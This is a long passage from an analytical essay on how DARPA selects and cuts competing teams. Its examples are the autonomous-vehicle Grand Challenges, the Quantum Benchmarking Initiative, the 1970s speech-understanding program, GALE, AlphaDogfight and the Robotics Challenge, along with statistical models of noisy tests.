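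Even with the fault, Princeton got farther than four teams that DARPA had chosen in the first round, including Cornell and Caltech. The other two alternates, Austin Robot Technology and Team Underdawg, did not reach the final. Reconsidering nine teams produced one respectable finalist and no contender for the prize. It also took very little of officials' time, about 45 hours on site plus travel if the second visits were as long as the first.

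Princeton was a slow starter, and Jamieson and Talwalkar could not guarantee that a slow starter of its kind would survive an early cut. An alternate list partly solves this problem because the agency can delay its decision on borderline teams without paying for all of them.

### Why one pick after the first race would have been wrong

On October 8, 2005, Stanford University's vehicle, Stanley, drove the 132 miles in 6 hours and 53 minutes and won the $2 million prize. Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. Gray Team also finished within the time limit. TerraMax, a large military truck entered by the Oshkosh Truck Corporation, stopped for the night on DARPA's orders and finished the next day, over the limit. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

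Stanford did not take part in the 2004 race; its team formed that July, four months later. It was able to compete because DARPA repeated the contest. If DARPA had instead given a development contract to the leader after the first race, as a contracted program might have, the money would have gone to Carnegie Mellon, and Stanford, the eventual winner, would never have competed. Shortlisting more of the 2004 teams would also have excluded Stanford.

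If a funder had supported only Carnegie Mellon, the leader in 2004, the best time in 2005 would have been little different, since Stanley finished only 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. Either Carnegie Mellon vehicle would have shown that a machine could cross the desert, and the team went on to win in 2007. The funder would probably still have had a working vehicle in 2005, unless the team had worked less hard without rivals. But it would have had less protection if the team's vehicles had failed on the day, and it would not have learned that a group starting from nothing could catch up with the leader in 15 months.

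Stanford was new to the contest but well resourced, with about 50 members, a university AI laboratory, engineers from Volkswagen and several corporate sponsors. The team treated the race as largely a software problem. It chose a commercial sport utility vehicle, had a first complete system running by December 2004 and then tested it over many hundreds of miles in the desert. DARPA later agreed, reporting that every vehicle in the final was mechanically capable of finishing and that software made the difference.

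Holding the race again also let teams change their approach. In 2004 the brothers David and Bruce Hall, entering as Team DAD, got third farthest with a pickup that sensed the terrain only through two video cameras, though professional roboticists had doubted it would get far. In 2005 they used a rotating laser scanner with 64 sensors and went 26 miles, four times as far as before but well short of the finish. DARPA also required every team to submit a technical paper and published the papers, so newcomers could study what others had built. Publishing them partly answered a common complaint about prizes, which the Congressional Research Service records in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2009), that competition discourages researchers from exchanging information.

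### Funded and unfunded teams in 2007

For the third race, the Urban Challenge, vehicles had to drive in traffic and obey California's driving rules. In May 2006 DARPA (2006) announced two ways to enter. A team could submit a proposal and receive up to $1 million for development, in return for giving the government limited rights to the technology. Teams that didn't apply for this money or didn't get it could still enter and qualify. DARPA funded 11 teams, and 78 others applied on the open track. The funded teams had to meet technical milestones to be paid, according to Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA's International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007). Tom's Hardware's *DARPA Urban Challenge to have multiple cash prizes* mentions that a team with a large aerospace sponsor turned the money down.

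The open track is also a rough test of how much the prize mattered. DARPA's legal authority to pay cash prizes lapsed in 2006, before the open track's October deadline, and PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* reported that winners would get trophies instead. Still, 78 teams applied. New Atlas reported that an under secretary of defense later restored the cash. The field was less than half as large as in 2005, but the task was also much harder, so the missing prize may explain little of the drop.

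DARPA again began with videos, which now had to show a vehicle making an emergency stop, following a lane and passing a parked car. At the site visits, vehicles also had to yield correctly at a four-way stop. According to DARPA, the semifinal had separate courses for different skills. On one, vehicles merged into and out of two-way traffic. Another, 2.8 miles long, tested lane keeping, steering between parked cars and parking in a marked space. The last had busy four-way stops and roadblocks that forced vehicles to turn around and plan a new route.

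DARPA treated its planned numbers of teams as flexible. Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007) reported that the agency had intended to invite 30 semifinalists, but 35 took part. It had room for 20 finalists but chose 11, mainly because professional drivers in 30 ordinary cars would share the streets with the robots. In effect, DARPA switched from ranking the vehicles to requiring a minimum level of safety, and it left places empty when too few seemed safe.

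Six vehicles finished on November 3, 2007. Stanford's crossed the line first and Carnegie Mellon's a minute later, but they had started at different times. Officials reviewed run times and traffic violations overnight, then gave the $2 million first prize to Carnegie Mellon, $1 million to Stanford and $500,000 to Virginia Tech.

Funded teams did far better than unfunded ones. Seven of the 11 funded teams reached the final, five finished and three took all the prizes. Of the 78 unfunded teams, four reached the final and only the University of Pennsylvania's Little Ben finished, though it missed the six-hour limit. Little Ben had Lockheed Martin as a sponsor and partner. Another unfunded finalist, from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, brought together five university institutes and had substantial help from industry, according to *Caroline* (2014), named after the team's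 car. A small independent team from Kokomo, Indiana, whose car advertised an Italian restaurant and a fabrication shop, still reached the semifinal. But the cars with the most resources performed best, according to Make's account from the event, *Cars Without Drivers* (2008).

These results don't show that DARPA's million-dollar grants caused the funded teams' success. The agency chose those teams for the quality of their proposals. The best of them, including Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had already performed strongly in 2005 and had rich sponsors, so they might well have won without the grants.

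The two later races suggest that open entry was most valuable while DARPA did not yet know who could do the work. In 2005, DARPA funded none of the vehicles, so the winner and every other finisher came through open entry. None of the top three did in 2007. By then the agency had watched 43 teams drive and could pick most of the strong ones from their proposals.

### What the races cost

DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 race and another $2 million on the prize. The $7.8 million covered contractors, site visits, environmental surveys, tracking equipment, control vehicles and the two events. About 100 government employees helped part-time. The $9.8 million total was less than half of what DARPA later paid Aurora alone for one phase of SPRINT, and it is still less after adjusting for inflation.

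The journalist Tweney reported a higher figure in *Eyes on the Prize*, a DARPA estimate of $22 million for the Grand Challenge, including the $2 million prize. That figure may cover both desert races, since DARPA bought much of the equipment for 2004 and reused it. The itemized report to Congress is the better source for 2005 alone. The 2007 race cost at least $3.5 million in prizes and up to $11 million in development money, not counting barriers, judges or drivers.

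The teams bore most of the cost. The Register (2006) reported that the most successful vehicles cost well over $1 million each, much of it in donated equipment. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 semifinalist teams of 2005. If each worked for a quarter of a year, at $100,000 per full year, their labor would have been worth about $25 million, two and a half times DARPA's total spending.

This makes the share spent on dropped teams a misleading measure for a prize challenge. In 2005 DARPA's share was zero, because it paid only the winner. Teams still duplicated each other's work, but universities, sponsors and volunteers supplied the money and labor. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, counts this shift of risk to the entrants among the advantages of prizes. It benefits the agency, but whether it benefits society depends on what the entrants and their backers would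 otherwise have done, and on how much 195 teams learned by solving many of the same problems separately.

### Did the races found the driverless-car industry?

Many people trace the driverless-car industry to these contests. Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology* calls Stanley's 2005 win a "birth moment". According to *Urban Challenge*, from Carnegie Mellon's engineering center NREC, the university's winning car of 2007 "directly influenced" most large driverless-vehicle programs. The two wins can hardly both be the industry's single origin, and the second claim comes from a member of the winning team.

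The best evidence for the claim is the later careers of the people involved. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, less than two years after the last race, and *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) calls it arguably a legacy of the contests. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and most of its key members left to start their own ventures. Kyle Vogt, from MIT's team, co-founded Cruise, another driverless-car company. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a paper on NVIDIA's self-driving research, credits the success of the 2007 race with leading to the commercial efforts and reports that many of the contests' key researchers were running them.

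The technology has more than one source. The same NVIDIA paper describes DAVE, a separate DARPA project on off-road driving that showed promise although its robot could not drive far without crashing. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, took off only after the races. In 2007, DARPA gave the vehicles closely spaced route points and teams could use high-precision satellite positioning, both of which ordinary cars lack. Tesla, one of the most prominent companies in the field, did not originate in the contests.

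The evidence supports the claim that the races brought together and trained many of the people who built the first self-driving companies, and persuaded sponsors that the problem was solvable. It does not show that the races created the industry, which would probably have emerged without them, though later and under partly different leaders. That counterfactual cannot be tested.

The military result Congress wanted came more slowly. In an article marking ten years since the first race, DARPA (2014) conceded that the effects of the challenges were not easy to quantify. By then the 2015 deadline for making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned was less than two years away. The agency's examples of military progress were Oshkosh's driverless truck for the Marine Corps and continuing development work by TORC Robotics, a partner in Virginia Tech's 2007 team.

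## What teams are judged on

The 2005 race tested vehicles directly on the goal, which was to drive the whole desert route. In most DARPA programs, officials have to choose among teams years before anyone has a finished product, so they judge a substitute, such as a design, a prototype or a test score. The quality of their choices depends on how well that substitute predicts the final result.

### What each kind of rule gets wrong

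With a threshold rule, the agency has to set the standard before it knows what is possible. Suppose six teams each have an independent 10% chance of meeting it. The chance that nobody passes is then 53%, and if that happens the agency must end the program or lower the standard. If each team has a 90% chance, the chance that everybody passes is 53%, and the agency would have paid for a test that eliminated no one. Correlated approaches make these extremes more likely. Six independent teams with even odds would all pass or all fail only 3% of the time, but if all six rely on the same component, they may pass or fail together depending on how well it performs.

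A ranking rule advances the top teams even when the whole field is weak, and it drops good teams when the field is strong. It can also eliminate a team over a score difference too small to be meaningful. A team can advance by outscoring its rivals on the test, whether or not it has come any closer to solving the problem.

The third possibility is expert judgement, in which officials weigh the evidence without a formula. They can see that a clumsy prototype contains a good idea, or that a high score was lucky. But outsiders can't check their reasoning. For example, DARPA published neither scores nor reasons when it chose Bell over Aurora in SPRINT. Experts may also favor designs they already understand.

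Scoring teams by numbers still requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the test and the passing mark. Many funders combine numerical scores with human ratings. South Korea, for example, uses benchmark scores and ratings from experts and users in its AI contest.

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's main current example of a threshold rule is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI). Quantum computers might solve some problems in chemistry and materials science that ordinary computers cannot. They store information in *qubits*, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 but are fragile, so most designs for a useful machine include error correction. Companies are trying to build qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits, silicon chips and particles of light, and no design has become standard.

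DARPA wants to know whether, by 2033, any of these approaches can reach *utility scale*, meaning that the value of a machine's computations exceeds its cost. The agency began with a pilot, Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC), to find designs that could produce a useful machine in under ten years, and expanded it into QBI in 2024. Microsoft and PsiQuantum advanced to the pilot's last phase, which has the same technical goals as QBI's final stage.

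The table shows the three stages and the companies that DARPA listed in each on October 8, 2026.

| Stage | What the company must show | Planned length | Most DARPA will pay | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A plausible concept for a useful machine | 6 months | $1 million | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | A credible research plan for building it | About 12 months | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
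| C | That the machine can be built and will work as designed | About 36 months | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

DARPA (2025) reported in April that it had chosen 18 companies for the first Stage A after reading short written proposals and hearing daylong presentations. *Stage B Selection* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the agency had moved 11 companies to Stage B by November. In October 2026, DARPA advanced four of the 11 to Stage C.

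DARPA insists that QBI is not a competition. Its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) explains that companies compete to get in but not against one another afterwards. DARPA sets no limit on how many may use the same kind of qubit, and it told applicants in 2026 that it judges proposals against its criteria, "not each other". BizWest's *Atom Computing advances in $300M DARPA quantum competition* (2026) wrongly calls QBI a competition in its headline.

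*DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft will supply Atom Computing with error-correction codes and help with algorithms as part of the program, although both companies are in Stage C. This suggests that they believe DARPA when it says they are not competing for one place, since rivals would be unlikely to cooperate this way. The help also makes their results slightly more correlated, because a flaw in Microsoft's codes could now delay both companies.

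#### How money limits the threshold

DARPA promises to pursue all viable approaches "for which there is available funding". Six companies in Stage C could together draw $1.8 billion. The quantum package that the Department of War announced in October contained $200 million of DARPA money, according to *Pentagon Announces $350M Quantum Computing Package* (Ivezic, 2026). IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and is worth up to $300 million, but anything beyond the first installment depends on future appropriations (Edwards, 2026, *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage*). If Congress provides too little, DARPA will have to rank companies that have all met the standard and choose among them.

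The companies must also contribute their own money, under terms set out in DARPA's March 2026 call for new entrants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026). In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year may not exceed half of what the company spends that year on developing its machine. A company that wants the full $300 million must therefore spend at least $600 million. In Stage B, $5 million is for tasks every company performs. The other $10 million is for preparing for Stage C and may not exceed a third of the company's annual development costs.

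This rule keeps companies from living on DARPA's money and makes private investors a second set of judges. It also means a sound design at a poorly financed company gets less support than the same design at IBM.

Nelson's argument for early cuts requires costs to rise steeply from stage to stage, as they do here. The agency spends at most $1 million on a company it rejects after Stage A, but might spend $300 million on that company in Stage C.

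#### Reopening the door

In March 2026, DARPA invited new companies into Stage A and was particularly interested in approaches it had not yet examined. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) reported that the agency had evaluated 20 companies by then. The French company Quandela joined in May. DARPA later extended the deadline from September 30 to November 30.

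Companies that DARPA has turned down may reapply if they can point to recent advances. Those that completed Stage A but went no further may also return, but they must contact the agency first. Like the second desert race, this limits the damage from a mistaken rejection. A threshold rule makes it easy to let companies return, because a late entrant doesn't take anyone's place and companies don't all have to be ready on the same date. Google Quantum AI joined Stage A in September 2025 and was still listed there 13 months later, by which time four companies had gone through Stage B.

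#### Who does the judging

DARPA employs an independent verification team of quantum experts, who use federal and state test facilities. It recruits some of these experts through a separate call. An organization that takes on this work may be barred from competing, and its staff must sign agreements on conflicts of interest and data protection.

In Stage A, the team reads a company's draft design, questions the company at a review in the fourth month, and later presents its understanding of the design back to the company. The presentation is a simple way to catch misunderstandings before they affect the outcome. In Stage C, the experts test hardware as well as review documents. According to IBM (2026), they will measure the hardware's components, engineering and overall architecture.

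Applying the threshold takes a great deal of expert judgement. "Plausible" has no numerical cutoff, and the government has discretion over which companies advance to each new stage. Applicants also partly define utility themselves. DARPA expects to measure computational value in dollars, but it asks each company to propose how to calculate the value of its own machine. A company could pass by choosing generous assumptions about what chemists will pay, unless the verifiers catch it.

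Outsiders would find it hard to tell if this happened. DARPA removes a company from its list when the company finishes a stage, and restores it only after they sign a contract for the next one. Five of the 16 companies it named in April 2025 were missing from the Stage B list that November: Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. None had reappeared by October 2026. Some may have failed the review, and others may have withdrawn, merged or still been negotiating. Companies that advance publicize it, so passing is worth something to them beyond DARPA's money. IonQ's chief executive called promotion to Stage C "a significant vote of confidence".

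DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, partly because the companies face different obstacles. This could be true even if each company is unlikely to succeed. If the six companies in Stage C were independent, each would need only an 11% chance of success to give even odds that at least one succeeds.

### Harpy and the speech targets of 1976

DARPA won't know for years whether its quantum examiners judged well. The results of its Speech Understanding Research program, which ran from 1971 to 1976 and had numerical targets from the start, are all known.

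The agency, then called ARPA, wanted computers that could understand continuous speech. It asked a group of experts whether anyone could build a system in three years that handled 10,000 words, any number of speakers and background noise in real time. They said no, but thought a more modest system was feasible in five years. Bill Woods of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) gave this account at a 1975 meeting recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975).

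The targets they settled on appear in Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, an account by the builders of one of the systems. By 1976 a system should:

- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room with a good microphone
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a narrow task
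- misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences
- run in a few times real time on a computer that performed 100 million instructions per second.

ARPA first paid five groups to build complete systems, and other laboratories to supply research on acoustics and phonetics. Around the midpoint, it dropped MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and had System Development Corporation (SDC) and Stanford Research Institute (SRI) work together. BBN and Carnegie Mellon University continued separately, leaving three efforts.

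#### Why the richer designs seemed right

Early experiments gave the teams good reason to build elaborate systems. People who tried to identify individual speech sounds from a *spectrogram*, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, were wrong about 25% of the time, even when they could name several possibilities. When they could also look up matching words and use their knowledge of what made sense, they identified 96% of the words. Woods concluded that grammar and meaning had to make up for what the sound left unclear.

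Most teams built systems in which separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning exchanged hypotheses. In Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II, the modules posted them on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could confirm, extend or reject them. BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), was broadly similar but had a fixed plan for which module to call next.

Carnegie Mellon also built a simpler system called Harpy. It grew out of a comparison of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon, according to the 1976 thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system*. Its builders made one large network from the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and the ways neighboring words run together, instead of coordinating separate modules while someone was speaking. Every path through the network was a sentence the system could recognize. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000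 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

Harpy then looked for the path that best matched the sound. It worked from left to right in short segments:

1. It extended every path it was still considering by one segment and scored how well each matched the sound so far.
2. It found the best score.
3. It discarded every path whose score was worse than the best by more than a set margin.
4. It moved on to the next segment.

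This method is called *beam search*. When the sound was clear, one path scored well above the rest, and Harpy dropped nearly all the others. If the sound was ambiguous, many paths had similar scores, so Harpy kept them until later words showed which fit best. It usually examined only about 3% of the network.

#### The results

The official tests took place in September 1976. The *branching factor* in the table measures how many words could come next at a typical point in a sentence, so a higher figure means a harder task.

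| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | Many | – | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets, and it used about a tenth of the computing power allowed. SRI's part of the joint system never ran fully on a large vocabulary.

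The comparison with the other institutions is unfair, though, because the targets fixed the size of the vocabulary but let each team choose how difficult its language would be. At a typical point in a sentence, HWIM had to choose among six times as many words as Harpy. Hearsay-II's error rate nearly tripled when this number, called the branching factor, rose from 33 to 46. Nobody knows how Harpy would have done on HWIM's travel-planning task, or HWIM on Harpy's.

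Harpy and Hearsay-II were given the same test, and Harpy was faster and more accurate. Erman and colleagues offer three reasons. Harpy was efficient enough to keep considering unpromising paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for how words run together, which they call an accident of the two systems' histories. It was also tested and adjusted much more, because its design was settled earlier and each trial took little computing time. The final version of Hearsay-II was put together only in August 1976, a month before the test. Erman and colleagues built Hearsay-II, so they had an interest in the second and third explanations. Both are plausible, though, and the researchers concede the main point, that Harpy was more efficient.

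Hearsay-II was tested on only 22 sentences, so its 9% error rate meant two mistakes, and a third would have put it over the 10% limit. A system that misunderstood 15% of sentences on average would make two mistakes or fewer in about a third of such tests. On a test of 184 sentences, like Harpy's, the same system would stay under 10% only about 3% of the time. Harpy's success was therefore solid evidence, but Hearsay-II's narrow result was mostly noise.

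#### Why the money stopped

In November 1975, ten months before the tests, ARPA's Major Carlstrom told the researchers that the program would end in another year, that funding was reaching "a very strained point" and that ARPA would probably find it hard to keep spending at the same level. This timing doesn't fit well with some histories of AI, which say that ARPA ended the program because it was disappointed. The program's five years were up. Its targets were for a demonstration, and ARPA had not promised a further phase to a team that met them.

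The results may still have made it harder to argue for more money. Harpy met every condition, but the conditions specified a quiet room, an artificial grammar and a narrow task, such as searching a collection of documents, a combination no military user faced. Harpy's network also grew quickly as the language became more complex, and any new kind of knowledge had to fit into the same rigid form.

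Harpy nevertheless resembled later speech recognizers more closely than its richer rivals did. Those recognizers also searched a network of possible sentences from left to right and discarded the weaker paths, but they used probabilities, which Dragon had attached to its network and Harpy's designers had removed. Researchers restored them in the 1980s, with values learned from large collections of recorded speech. The phonetician Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the program in 1977, later used a network much like Harpy's in a theory of how people recognize words. Beam search is still used in speech recognition and machine translation.

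The targets did not measure the value of the losing designs. Holmes (1992), in *Natural Language Processing In Speech Understanding Systems*, records the argument that the program contributed more to artificial intelligence than to speech science. The best example is the blackboard, which researchers soon used to combine data from several sensors and to work out protein structures.

According to kube-dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s under program manager Charles Wayne, who organized the work around shared evaluation. Every team took the same test, which removed the worst flaw in the 1976 comparison.

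### GALE's accuracy targets

The Global Autonomous Language Exploitation program (GALE), which began in 2005, judged teams on shared tests with strict thresholds. DARPA funded three large consortia, led by BBN, IBM and SRI, to translate Arabic and Chinese text and speech into English. To continue, a team had to reach an accuracy target that rose with each phase, toward about 95% in the last.

Translation is harder to score than a race, because a sentence has many correct translations. In GALE, a human editor compared the machine's output with a correct translation and made as few changes as possible to give it the right meaning in readable English. The error rate was the number of changes divided by the number of words in the correct translation. If the correct translation had 40 words and the output needed four changes, the error rate was 10% and the accuracy 90%.

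This measure is close to the work needed to repair a translation, which users care about, but it counts every change equally. A missing "not" and a missing "the" each count as one edit, although only the missing "not" could mislead an intelligence analyst. A team could therefore reach its target by fixing hundreds of minor errors while leaving the dangerous ones in place.

Human editing was also too slow and expensive for everyday development. Between official tests, the teams adjusted their systems using automatic scores, which measure how closely the output resembles existing human translations. These scores were a proxy for the human-editing measure, which was itself a proxy. The teams also learned to merge the output of several translation systems, often from different members of a consortium, because the merged version usually scored better than any single system's output.

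These were reasonable responses to a demanding target with a near deadline, and they improved the translations. They also favored refining the statistical methods the teams already had. Neural networks replaced those methods in the mid-2010s, after GALE had ended. Neural translation was hardly practical on the computers of 2005, so the targets can't fairly be blamed for its absence. Still, a team that must beat last year's accuracy has little reason to start on a method that will score worse for several years.

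### AlphaDogfight and the limits of a simulator

For the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA asked eight teams to write software that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter in one-on-one combat using only its gun. At the final event, in August 2020, the programs fought one another and the best four advanced to a knockout round. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Its program then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none.

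The simulator gave Heron's program some advantages. The program always received its opponent's exact position and movement, which a real pilot has to track by eye and with imperfect sensors. A fighter did damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone in front of its nose, and Heron's program was extremely good at aiming during a head-on pass. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because of the risk of collision. Because simulated collisions killed no one, an aggressive program risked less than a human pilot trained to avoid them.

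None of this was cheating, and the ranking of the programs was still valid because they all had the same information. But the conditions favored the software over the pilot, so the contest was weaker evidence that software could beat a pilot in the air.

DARPA addressed this gap with follow-on tests in its Air Combat Evolution program. In December 2022, software from several teams flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for software control, with safety pilots aboard. One team was Shield AI, which had bought Heron. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. That September, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to take over.

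DARPA did not disclose who won. The flights showed that software could maneuver close to another aircraft safely and within the rules, which the 2020 contest had barely tested, but they did not confirm that contest's 5–0 score.

### What makes a criterion predict usefulness

The earlier formula for the best of several results can include the quality of the test. Let r be the correlation between a team's score and the eventual usefulness of its work, both normally distributed. If the agency keeps the top scorer among n independent teams, the expected usefulness of its work is

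mean + r · σ · e(n)

Choosing between two teams with a perfect test (r = 1) gains 0.56σ, about the same as choosing among five with a mediocre test (r = 0.5). Doubling those five teams to ten raises the gain from 0.58σ to 0.77σ, while keeping five teams and improving the test to r = 0.7 raises it to 0.81σ. For an agency with a weak test, a better one can easily be worth more than several extra teams, though agencies tend to regard testing as overhead.

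The simplest improvement is a longer test, which reduces the role of luck. The speech program could easily have given Hearsay-II 184 sentences instead of 22. More sentences would not have solved the other problem, which was that each institution had chosen its own language. To solve that, the agency has to set the difficulty itself. QBI can't fully do this because trapped-ion and photonic machines have different weak points, which is a good reason for it to rely on experts instead of a common score.

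The correlation also changes once teams know the test. A measure that tracked real progress last year may stop doing so when teams devote their best people to raising it. Withholding details of the test helps prevent teams from memorizing the answers. In 2004 DARPA didn't give the desert teams the route until shortly before the start, and the Hearsay-II team tested its system on sentences it had never processed. Secrecy doesn't help with features that every test in a series lacks, such as the uncertain sensors missing from the AlphaDogfight simulator. An agency can find those only by occasionally running a more realistic trial, even a small one, and checking whether it ranks the teams in the same order.

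Finally, a score should not be treated as more precise than it is. The agency could borrow a rule from Harpy's search and keep every team within a set margin of the leader, which would avoid some of the faults of both thresholds and rankings. The margin could be the test's measurement error, with a minimum standard so that the best of a bad field does not survive by default. The agency would lose some control over its budget because it would not know in advance how many teams it would fund.

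## When to cut, and how many to keep

Each month the agency waits before a cut gives it better evidence about which team to keep, but it must also pay every team for another month. An early cut relies on a short, noisy interim test, so it is more likely to be a *wrongful cut*, in which the agency drops the team that would have ended up best.

### How often a noisy test picks the wrong team

Suppose that one of two teams would eventually do better than the other by an amount δ. The agency scores both teams, and each score contains a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Both errors affect the comparison, so the difference between the scores has an error of s√2. The worse team scores higher with probability

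Φ(−δ / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose one battery team would eventually reach 440 watt-hours per kilogram and another 420, and that after a six-month phase the agency can predict each team's final result with an error of 40. The chance of cutting the better team is then Φ(−20/56.6), or 36%. If the error shrinks with the square root of time, a phase four times as long, or two years, would halve the error to 20 and lower the chance to Φ(−20/28.3), or 24%.

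The expected loss in the table is the gap multiplied by the chance of a wrongful cut, because the harm depends on both.

| True gap (Wh/kg) | Wrongful cut after 6 months | Wrongful cut after 24 months | Expected loss after 6 months | Expected loss after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 43% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 36% | 24% | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 19% | 4% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Waiting barely improves the choice between nearly equal teams, and if one team is far ahead, the short test already shows it. Waiting helps most when the gap is about the same size as s. The expected loss from choosing early is largest there, but it is still only about a quarter of s.

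Whether to wait therefore depends on what the improvement is worth. If a team costs $1 million a month, keeping the second team for another 18 months costs $18 million. With a gap of 20, the expected improvement is 2.4 watt-hours per kilogram, at over $7 million each. With a gap of 50, it is 7.5, at $2.4 million each.

The agency doesn't know the true gap, but it can see how far one team leads on the test. Suppose teams' final results vary with a standard deviation of 50, as in the earlier battery example, and the agency had no reason to favor either team at the start. The trailing team then has a 39% chance of really being the better one if it is behind by 20 after six months, and an 8% chance if it is behind by 100. It would make sense to cut early when the lead is large and wait when it is small. DARPA's contracts make this difficult, because the agency usually has to decide on each option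 by a date set in advance.

### Keeping two instead of waiting

The agency can also protect itself by keeping more teams. Suppose one of four battery teams would reach 440 and the other three would reach 420. The table shows how often the agency would cut the best team.

| Teams kept | Cut after 6 months | Cut after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 45% |
| 2 | 34% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |

Cutting to two teams after six months is less likely to eliminate the best team than cutting to one after 24, but the agency must still choose between the two later. At $1 million per team per month, funding all four teams for two years and then choosing one costs $96 million, and the agency picks the best team 55% of the time. If it cuts to two after six months and chooses between them at the end of the second year, it spends $60 million, which is $36 million less, and its chance of picking the best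 team falls by roughly six percentage points, to about half.

All of this assumes the test is noisy but fair. If a test systematically favors approaches that mature quickly, measuring more precisely only makes the agency more confident in the wrong answer. A longer phase gives slow starters time to catch up, but this benefit does not follow the square-root rule. In the example, a two-year wait would be too short if a team's design only started to work in the third year.

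### The Robotics Challenge, 2012 to 2015

DARPA's Robotics Challenge is a good case for studying cuts, because teams that DARPA declined to fund could continue at their own expense. The agency began the challenge in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear disaster, to develop robots that could work in places too dangerous for people.

Teams could enter on four tracks. DARPA paid Track A teams to build a robot and its software, and Track B teams to write software only. Teams without DARPA funding could enter with software on Track C or with their own robots on Track D.

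The software teams first competed in a simulator, in June 2013. The best teams could receive money for the next stage, and DARPA lent them humanoid robots called Atlas, which it had ordered from Boston Dynamics under a contract worth about $10.9 million. The simulator was a cheap way to test a team's software before giving the team an expensive robot. A team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) entered the simulator round without funding and tied for sixth place in the next round.

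#### The Trials of December 2013

Sixteen teams brought robots to a Florida speedway for the Trials. They attempted eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, climbing a ladder, opening doors, cutting through a wall and closing valves. Each task was worth up to four points, for a maximum of 32.

DARPA (2013) offered the top eight teams up to $1 million each to prepare for the Finals. This ranking rule decided only who received money. The other eight teams could still go to the Finals, as could new entrants.

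SCHAFT, a Japanese company, led with 27 points. Google bought it, and in early 2014 SCHAFT gave up its DARPA funding and moved to the self-funded track. DARPA used the freed money to support THOR and ViGIR, two of the three teams that had tied for ninth place with 8 points. The third, from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), continued without DARPA's money.

The table shows SCHAFT and the 12 Trials teams that also competed in the Finals in June 2015.

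| Team | Trials points | DARPA funding for the Finals | Place in the Finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHAFT | 27 | Offered, but left | Did not compete |
| IHMC Robotics | 20 | Offered | 2 |
| Tartan Rescue (Carnegie Mellon) | 18 | Offered | 3 |
| MIT | 16 | Offered | 6 |
| RoboSimian (NASA) | 14 | Offered | 5 |
| TRACLabs | 11 | Offered | 9 |
| WPI | 11 | Offered | 7 |
| Trooper (Lockheed Martin) | 9 | Offered | 18 |
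| KAIST | 8 | None | 1 |
| THOR | 8 | From SCHAFT's share | 13 |
| ViGIR | 8 | From SCHAFT's share | 16 |
| DRC-Hubo | 3 | None | 8 |
| HKU (Hong Kong) | 3 | None | Tied for last |

#### KAIST's win

Each of the 23 teams in the Finals had two attempts at the course, and the better one counted. KAIST, IHMC and Tartan Rescue all completed the eight tasks, so their times decided the prizes. KAIST finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, about six minutes ahead of IHMC, and won $2 million. KAIST's team leader, JunHo Oh, said first place didn't make his robot the best in the world (Pellerin, 2015, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*).

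Luck played some part in the order of the top three teams. Carnegie Mellon's team had a strong lead after the first day, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), but the other two overtook it on the second. KAIST would not have won if each team had been given one attempt instead of two.

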